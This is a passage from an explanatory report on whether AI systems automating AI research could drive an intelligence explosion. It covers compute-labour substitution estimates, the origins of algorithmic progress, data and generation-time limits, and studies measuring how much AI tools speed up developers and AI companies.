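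The condition for endless acceleration depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, the loop can accelerate forever only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI.

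### Two opposite estimates from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded to changing prices. If companies greatly increase compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, compute and labor must be good substitutes. In a plot of the logarithm of compute per employee against the logarithm of wages relative to compute prices, the slope is σ.

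The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations. Wages come from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. The headcounts include product and operations staff as well as researchers. Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used each year.

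They fitted two versions of the model. The first counts research compute directly. The second counts the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. This version reflects the idea that a test on a small model may reveal little about a much larger one, so useful experiments have to grow with the frontier. The two versions gave opposite results, and most variations of the method left the contrast in place:

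| Sample or method | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The first version suggests that labour can easily replace compute, while the second suggests that it can't replace experiments at all. The second version's main estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check. But when compute prices are calculated differently, the first version gives a σ of 0.89, which is below the threshold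 of 1, though the difference isn't statistically significant.

The versions give different results because the price of compute fell while training runs grew enormously. A single calculation became much cheaper relative to a researcher's salary, so the companies appear to have bought compute instead of labour. But an experiment at the scale of the latest model became more expensive, and the companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on such experiments, as people do when they can't find a substitute for something.

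Neither version is clearly better. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, but it changed the estimate completely. The second version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that their estimate could be badly wrong if that number actually changed.

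Epoch AI later estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model's weights. This makes the ratio nine to one instead of one to three, perhaps partly because the sources define training differently. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar shares for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

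An error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ if the error were the same every year, because the method uses only changes over time. But nobody knows whether the ratio was stable. The 90% figure shows that OpenAI found experiments valuable enough to spend most of its research compute on them, but not whether better researchers could have learned as much from fewer or smaller ones.

So we can't tell from the data whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed, and conclude that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow. Theory hasn't answered the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model of the loop but leaves shortages of training and experimental compute to future research.

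### Why past algorithmic gains depended on scale

Even if a laboratory has enough compute for its experiments, better algorithms might help it less once its training runs stop growing. Anson Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this gain.

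They first took a small Transformer, replaced its modern components with older ones one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, the leading older architecture for language, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for inventions they didn't test brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

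They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When these results are extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the switch to an early kind of Transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency. Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, adds a factor of 3.7, and inventions that help equally at all scales add a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent inventions account for 88% of that in logarithmic terms.

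So measured algorithmic efficiency can rise steadily without new inventions. If researchers had discovered nothing after the Transformer but companies had kept building larger models, efficiency compared with an LSTM would still have risen, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of recent models can appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers.

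A loop running on fixed compute would lose this part of the growth. A laboratory already gets the full benefit of Transformers at its present scale, so it could improve only by finding something new. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the later inventions together made training at most about ten times as efficient from 2017 to 2023, or a little less than 1.5 times a year. Many calculations of r assume that efficiency triples every year. Using 1.5 instead would reduce r to little more than a third of its value.

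That correction is probably too large. The total of 3,360 is lower than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and some of that gap may come from better data or from many small inventions that nobody tested. If the whole gap arose after 2017, yearly progress would have been about twofold. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument that the earlier estimate may be about ten times too high, in which case there is no gap to explain. The study excludes reasoning models and other advances in reinforcement learning, and its largest models had only 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation.

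Progress with a fixed supply of chips could also come in jumps. If AI researchers found another invention as good as the Transformer, a laboratory with large computers would benefit immediately. But such inventions have been rare and, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, may look unimpressive in small models.

### Getting more from less compute

AI researchers might get around a shortage of compute in several ways. The simplest is to work on improvements that small experiments can reveal. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the components they tested helped about equally at every scale they tried, so researchers could test such components with little compute. But the combined effect of these components was modest, and this approach would miss the inventions that mattered most.

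Researchers could also learn to extrapolate better from small experiments. If a run with a thousandth of the compute reliably predicts the result of a full-sized one, a laboratory can do a thousand experiments with the compute it would have used for one. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model and find that a constant factor makes no difference to whether the loop explodes, because it raises the number of experiments only once. To remove the bottleneck, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolation as they improve, so that the same chips could support a growing number of informative experiments.

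Past attempts at extrapolation have had mixed success. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage using very small models, which suggests that researchers can sometimes recognise a scale-dependent invention with little compute. However, Gundlach's team already knew what to look for. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used small models to work out how to divide compute between model size and data. Their recommendation was wrong for larger models, partly because the test models were too small, and Chinchilla scaling later corrected it. Chan and colleagues expect that more research could produce better methods of extrapolation, but leave open how much better.

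Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason why past data may make compute look more essential than it is. AI companies expected to have much more compute each year, so they looked for algorithms that work well at large scale and had little reason to look for ones that make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. If compute stopped growing, AI systems could search for these, as academic laboratories with few chips already do to some extent. This is plausible, but past data can't show how much such a search would find, since the leading companies never had to try it.

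Forethought argues that fully automated AI development could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months on fixed computing power. That forecast holds only if extra AI thinking remains valuable for a long time. A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people had already made a lot of progress. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People cost more at the start, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run and one kind of task, and better agents might keep finding improvements for longer.

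### Which data can machines make for themselves?

Chan and colleagues warn that the supply of internet data for training is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to demonstrate anything useful to systems more capable than themselves.

Better data selection helps for a while. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets differed by less than a factor of three in training efficiency, while the creators of a newer one claimed a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues regard filtering as a one-time boost, but they expect post-training data to be easier to expand, because AI systems could help design the tasks and environments in which later models learn.

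Compute can replace human data best in fields where a machine can check its own answers, because every additional attempt gives the model something to learn from. To learn programming, a model can write a thousand programs, run them against tests, and learn from those that pass. In mathematics, software can check a formal proof line by line.

In biology, testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. An AI system can propose a molecule in seconds, but finding out whether it slows a disease takes experiments on cells, then animals, then patients. An agent that tests one program every five minutes gets about 105,000 results in a year, whereas one that waits a week for each cell experiment gets 52. A laboratory can run many experiments at once, but each costs money and the results are noisy. The agent also can't use the result of one experiment to plan others that are already running.

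Ord points out that even a system with unlimited compute might not do well in fields where answers can't be scored cleanly and automatically. AI research includes work that is easy to score this way, such as speeding up training code, and work that is harder to score, such as choosing research directions. A shortage of data is therefore less likely to stop AI systems from improving training code than to keep them weak in fields where learning depends on slow measurements.

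Researchers disagree about how seriously a shortage of data would limit AI progress as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite one analysis in which most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a data bottleneck unlikely. They also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If Millidge is right, a laboratory that automated everything except the supply of good data would soon slow down.

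### How short can one turn of the loop become?

Even if compute and data are plentiful, the self-improvement loop takes time. Ord argues that many models of an intelligence explosion leave out this delay. In these models, improvement is continuous, so each tiny gain immediately starts producing further gains.

Ord's alternative model has separate steps. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth turn of the loop and ΔAₙ the amount by which it raises capability A. Capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions both hold:

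1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite value.
2. The sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Each turn adds a finite amount, so capability can become infinite only after infinitely many turns. The first condition makes infinitely many turns fit into a finite time. The second makes their total gain infinite.

The first condition requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time is finite. If successive turns of the loop take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, and the loop has turned just over 12,000 times after ten years. If the nth turn instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and even small and shrinking gains can then carry capability to infinity.

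Ord illustrates the extreme case with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. Each doubling in speed makes them think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings finish within four years.

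Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four take two years, one year, six months and three months, as before, but every later one also takes three months:

| Time since the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 times | 16 times |
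| 4 years | Infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | – | 512 times |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 times |

The floor keeps speed from becoming infinite, but progress remains extremely fast. Growth accelerates for less than four years and then becomes exponential, with speed increasing 16-fold every year, compared with about 1.4-fold at the start. Nobody could tell the cases with and without the floor apart during the first three years and nine months.

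Progress can keep accelerating after the generation time reaches its minimum, if each generation brings a larger gain than the last. For example, if a system squared its capability every three months, a capability of 2 would become 4, then 16, 256 and 65,536 within a year. The time needed for each doubling would shrink towards zero, but capability would never become infinite in finite time. Ord therefore considers very fast but finite growth much more likely than growth that reaches infinity.

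Some minimum time between generations of AI systems seems almost certain. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can currently take three months or more. AI systems can rewrite their own scaffold in seconds, but Ord expects such changes to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Developers can also keep improving an existing model through post-training, though nobody knows how much this can achieve. If training became three times as efficient, a laboratory could train an equally good model in one month instead of three, or it could spend the same three months training a better model, in which case the generation time wouldn't fall.

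Some research also has to be done in sequence, however many researchers there are. If a project needs ten week-long experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, it takes at least ten weeks. Faster thinking would shorten the time between experiments, but not the experiments themselves. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this kind of limit as an objection to the usual models, in which a larger workforce simply gets more done.

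Ord's theorem thus rules out much less than it might seem to. If self-improvement made AI research ten times as fast and then stopped accelerating it, the field would still advance as much each year as it previously did in a decade. Ord considers such a pace potentially dangerous, even though it would not approach infinity.

### The slower loops through chips and revenue

AI systems can also help to produce more and better chips, which adds slower feedback loops to the fast one in software. The quickest of these slower loops is probably chip design, where AI systems improve the layout of chips that existing factories can make. Google's adoption of a circuit that AlphaEvolve simplified is a small example. Improving the factories and their machines takes longer. Ord suggests that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's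 chips, could take decades.

Better models also bring in money for more compute, which creates an economic loop. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is obviously already active within individual companies. They report that AI companies' revenue has typically tripled each year, but that investors still provide most of the money. The loop therefore depends heavily on what investors expect, and it could weaken suddenly if they lost confidence, even while the models kept improving.

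*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model. It divides research into sectors, such as software and hardware, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth accelerates if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none of them is strong enough alone. In the simplified version that Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths add up and the total has to exceed 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself, but economic loops with a combined strength of 0.4 would raise the total to 1.1, and growth would accelerate.

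In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth reaches infinity within six years if AI systems do all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. The result holds even if AI systems can't do some tasks, provided that automation advances fast enough. This seriously challenges the view that fixed compute will stop the software loop, because compute would not stay fixed.

But the date is hard to take literally. Chan and colleagues describe hardware cycles as years long, so six years allows many generations of software but only a few rounds of designing chips, building factories and filling data centres. Ord's argument implies that growth could not reach infinity through steps that long. The simulation better supports the claim that a small amount of automation in other fields can greatly strengthen the software loop than the claim that anything will become infinite in six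 years.

The loop through the whole economy also seems weak so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. An economy growing that slowly can't keep paying for ever larger computers. If AI investment started at 1% of a country's output and tripled every year, it would take up 81% after four years, and it couldn't triple again unless output had grown enormously.

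Companies may run into other limits before they run out of money. Data centres need electricity, chips from a small number of factories, and the consent of the people who live nearby. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the previous three years were worth $85 billion. Regulation that delays the release of new models could also slow the revenue loop by delaying sales.

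These obstacles have not stopped the growth of compute so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every seven months. If opposition or a power shortage stopped this growth, the slower loops would stop too, but the software loop would continue on the chips that companies already own.

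## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

AI tools probably make staff at the leading AI companies noticeably faster, but nobody has reliably measured by how much. Published figures for 2025 and 2026 range from a 19% slowdown to an eightfold gain. They differ in large part because the studies measure different things, only some of which can be used to judge whether a self-improvement loop could sustain itself.

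### Faster tasks, people, programmes and models

A claim that AI "speeds up research" can refer to any of four quantities:

- the time that one task takes
- the amount that one person produces
- the pace of a whole research programme
- the growth in the capabilities of new models

A very large gain on a single task can have a small effect on the research programme. Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours would now take 64, with 60 hours of other work and 4 hours of coding, so it would go only about 1.56 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit, because its engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

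Output per person is harder to interpret, because people change how they work when AI speeds up some of their tasks. If the same researcher still codes for 16 hours of a 40-hour week but uses AI to write ten times as much code, her week's work would have taken 184 hours without it. She could truthfully report that she works 4.6 times as fast. But she spends no more time choosing experiments or interpreting results, so if the extra code isn't very useful, her research hardly advances any faster.

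Model capabilities also grow because companies train on more compute. Even if research became twice as fast, capabilities would not grow twice as fast unless compute did too.

### Two randomized trials

A randomized trial gives the most rigorous evidence, because chance decides which tasks allow AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers did 246 real tasks on public software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers described each task in advance, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for it.

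Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because the developers used tools from the first half of 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The projects were also a hard case for AI, with more than a million lines of code on average, strict quality standards and contributors who knew the code very well. The developers' estimates of AI's effect on their speed were off by about 40 percentage points. That error matters more today, because most later evidence on uplift comes from people's own estimates.

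METR (2026), which had run this trial, began another in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

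METR nevertheless believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before. It considers the new data an unreliable guide to the size of the gain, for several reasons:

- Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.
- Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.
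- Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of these tasks.
- Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

Leaving even a modest number of tasks out of a trial could change its result. Suppose that tasks like the 20-hour one would fill a fifth of a developer's time without AI, and that AI saves 4% on everything else. The overall saving would be about 21%, but a trial without those tasks would measure only 4%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds for these developers. The trials also measure only time per software development task, so they leave out most of what determines the pace of AI research.

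### A company that tried to double its output

Company records offer another way to avoid relying on people's impressions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a public target in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which developers merge once they accept it.

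The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Output changed little when the company announced the target, but rose later as each developer began to use AI and then used it more.

AI may have caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain built up as the developer used it more. That remaining gain is less certain, because developers who produce more for some other reason will also accumulate more AI-written code.

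Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave estimated gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Still, the estimated gain depends heavily on the method, even with unusually good data.

The developers don't seem to have gamed the target. Splitting work into smaller pieces would have made pull requests smaller, but their median size rose from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. This difference may help explain why Becker and colleagues found no gain in mature projects.

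Code review changed the most. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People left written comments on about 39% of all pull requests before and 21% after, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

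So the company avoided a review bottleneck partly by checking less. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals miss many defects and are a poor measure of how easy the code will be to maintain. An AI laboratory that similarly relaxed its review of training code might not notice an error until it had wasted an expensive training run.

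Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case because it put no limits on AI use, so they regard the effect as an upper bound for the industry. Leading AI companies may be even more favourable cases, because their staff often get new models first. But pull requests per developer measure output, and the study doesn't show how valuable the added code was or how much it would speed up research.

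### What technical workers report

Surveys can ask about value directly, but they rely on people's judgement. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

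The 40-hour example shows how a researcher can honestly give both answers. METR's own example is an interactive dashboard for a project's data, which would take a long time to build by hand but isn't very important for the project. AI makes such work quick, so people do more of it, and the time AI appears to save grows faster than the value of what they produce.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual gains, reported the smallest increases of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect the public work of only two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

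Respondents estimated that the value gain was 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The rise could be real even if all the numbers are too high, since people may exaggerate by a similar amount at each date. However, respondents estimated the 2025 figure from memory a year later.

Anthropic reports a larger gain. In March 2026, it polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold compared with working without AI. Some of the difference from METR's survey may be real, because these employees had a stronger model than most of METR's respondents. But Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and that many respondents didn't think carefully about biases or the exact question.

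METR suspects that people in such surveys imagine doing all their AI-assisted work by hand, including work they would never have started without AI. Anthropic's question tried to prevent this by asking only about projects that employees would have worked on anyway, but they may not have kept to that restriction. In one case, Claude made more than 800 fixes that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Counting all four years would give an enormous speedup, but Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude.

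The largest figure is also the weakest measure of research progress. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. The amount of code merged per engineer had stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, so something clearly changed when Claude began to run code by itself. But we would expect an eightfold rise if coding came to take very little time and effort, whether or not research moved much faster.

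Overall, the evidence supports a moderate gain in output per person. A fourfold gain in some kinds of engineering is plausible, but no controlled study has found anything close to it. Nobody has published a direct measurement of how much AI speeds up a whole AI research programme.

### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent estimated

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself. They multiply three terms, and a product greater than 1 means the loop is strong enough.

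1. The return to research, r, is about 1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of staff and the amount of compute, so output and effort have grown at about the same rate.
2. The response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5. Across models, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, or about 15 points when it grows tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.
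3. The remaining term is the increase in research effort that one additional ECI point brings. For the product to exceed 1, this term must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each point must therefore make research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. If staff are now four times as productive, the average log gain per point is ln(4)/16, or about 0.087, which is an increase of about 9%. The product of the three terms is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. A gain of 15% per point would have required productivity to rise about ninefold over the same 16 points.

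The third term is by far the weakest. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it and consider a fourfold gain very likely too high. They point out that research effort rises less than people's productivity, because research needs compute as well as people. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If staff productivity is given a weight of one-third, a fourfold gain in it raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold.

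The first term could be wrong in the other direction. The yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency is an estimate for pretraining, and one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list puts progress at tenfold a year when it includes all other improvements, such as post-training. If that estimate is right and research effort grew as they assume, the return to research is about 2.1. The table shows how much these choices matter:

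| Assumptions | Gain in research effort per ECI point | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift, efficiency triples yearly | 9% | 0.56 |
| Fourfold uplift, efficiency grows tenfold yearly | 9% | 1.18 |
| Twofold uplift, efficiency triples yearly | 4% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold uplift for staff, who have a weight of one-third | 3% | 0.19 |
| Twofold uplift for staff, who have a weight of one-third | 1.5% | 0.09 |

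A single optimistic assumption about algorithmic progress puts the loop above the threshold, but more realistic assumptions about uplift put it far below. In the last two rows, the loop would need to be roughly 5 and 11 times as strong to sustain itself. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also concludes that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

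Cunningham and colleagues describe a way to estimate the third term without surveys. If a company spends its money efficiently, the gain per ECI point equals the share of its research spending that goes to running AI systems, multiplied by a number that measures the extent to which better AI can substitute for more AI. Existing estimates put this number between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, running AI systems would have to take up about half of all research spending for the gain to reach the threshold of 0.15. No company publishes its share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. The estimates of 0.15 to 0.3 date from 2023 and combine studies of different tasks, so this method is hardly more reliable than surveys, but it also suggests that 9% is too high.

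OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. If AI does a growing part of the research, each improvement in AI matters more. But the extra inference also counts as research effort, and if effort is growing faster than progress, the return to research is lower than 1.

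Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising. They argue that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since the earliest models could hardly help at all. An average over 16 points could hide such a change. For example, if productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but the recent gain would be about 19%, above the threshold.

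The estimate can therefore show only that the loop was probably too weak on average since early 2025, not that it is too weak today. Two of its creators, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They consider the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop.

### Has AI progress itself sped up?

If AI were making research much faster, model capabilities should eventually improve faster too. The ECI is suited to testing this because it covers a long period. Its method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The method uses no information about dates or compute, yet its capability estimates rise roughly linearly over time. Its developers suggest using it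 to detect sudden accelerations.

The units of Epoch AI's scale are arbitrary. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between these two models. Only changes in the slope of scores over time can show an acceleration.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. AI is very unlikely to have caused this acceleration by doing research, since coding agents came into wide use only in 2025, and the trials from early 2025 found no gain. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. The index kept rising at about the same pace in 2025 and 2026, even though AI use in research grew enormously.

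The calibration numbers show how strong this evidence is. Tripling algorithmic efficiency each year adds about 7 ECI points a year, and increasing training compute 4.5-fold each year adds about 10 more. The total of 17 is close to the observed pace. If coding became ten times faster and the research programme 1.56 times faster, as in the earlier example, algorithms would add 11 points instead of 7, and capabilities would grow only about a quarter faster. That increase could be hard to see in a year or two of data. If the whole programme ran four times as fast, capabilities would grow by about 38 points a year, and the change would be obvious in the data.

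Progress could therefore have stayed steady even if engineers now work much faster, but not if research as a whole had suddenly become four times as fast. AI may still be contributing, by supplying part of the growth in research effort that keeps progress steady.

Naam cites this lack of visible acceleration in his case against an imminent explosion. He also reads OpenAI's data as showing that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* on the economics blog Noahpinion. If people must still connect these pieces, the time they spend doing so limits the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. People frequently intervene when OpenAI's agents work on longer tasks, which supports his view to some extent. But a researcher who supervises many such agents at once could still get much more done.

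Naam doubts that this would be enough. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that running more agents in parallel helps solve many problems sooner, but the benefit often falls off very quickly for harder problems. He accepts that the experimental data are limited and that better coordination between agents could change the result.

Leaders of AI companies describe the situation very differently. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic as writing that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening". A year earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". These statements are mainly about who does the work, and the companies' data support them on that point. Anthropic goes further and claims that AI already makes the company move much faster.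 Its evidence is mostly the rise in output per person.

A more demanding test is whether AI has made progress twice as fast. As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. Leighton Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged its current pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. Both statements can be true, because progress can double for other reasons or only briefly. Woodhouse concludes that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement, but that definition requires full autonomy, which a faster pace doesn't show.

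The strongest evidence for an acceleration comes from a METR report on Anthropic's internal progress, which Noahpinion describes and quotes. METR found that progress sped up in late 2025 and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". That 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. For example, if the pace had doubled, it would have been 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

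Suppose that Anthropic's measure behaves like the ECI and that compute still adds 10 points a year. For the total to double from 17 to 34 points a year, algorithmic progress would have to add 24 points instead of 7, making it more than three times as fast. That would be a much larger effect than the public record suggests, and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would then look less exaggerated than the controlled studies imply.

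Outsiders can't check this, however. METR used non-public data and Anthropic's own capability index, not the ECI. The ≈80% is a guess, and progress can speed up more at one company than in the best score across all companies. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger TheZvi thinks some people are overreacting to the report but should have taken the companies' earlier statements more seriously.

Even if METR is right, the acceleration may not be self-sustaining. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Noahpinion summarises, find that AI progress has sped up but each unit of it has cost more. If companies are speeding up research partly by running far more AI agents, as the growth of OpenAI's coding inference suggests, the pace depends on how quickly they can keep adding compute.

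## When would the gap between humans and machines widen?

Machines would keep pulling ahead on a task only if they improved at it faster than people who also use machines, and only while the task left room for improvement. Faster AI research makes this more likely but isn't enough. A laboratory could double the pace of its research and still gain nothing on tasks where people are already close to the best possible performance, or where better training algorithms don't help.

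### Three human baselines

A capability gap depends on the task, the measure of success and the people in the comparison. For example, if the task is to find the errors in a long contract within a day, a machine might find more errors than a lawyer working alone, about as many as a lawyer with AI tools, and fewer than a law firm that assigns ten people and several AI systems.

Unaided people improve slowly, so almost any steady progress in AI will eventually widen the gap with them. People with AI tools are harder to outpace, because their tools improve when the machines do. Suppose that a machine and a person with tools start level at 1.00 and that the machine improves by 30% a year. The person improves by 10% a year if most of her work still depends on her own speed and skill, or by 25% if she can pass on most of the machine's gains:

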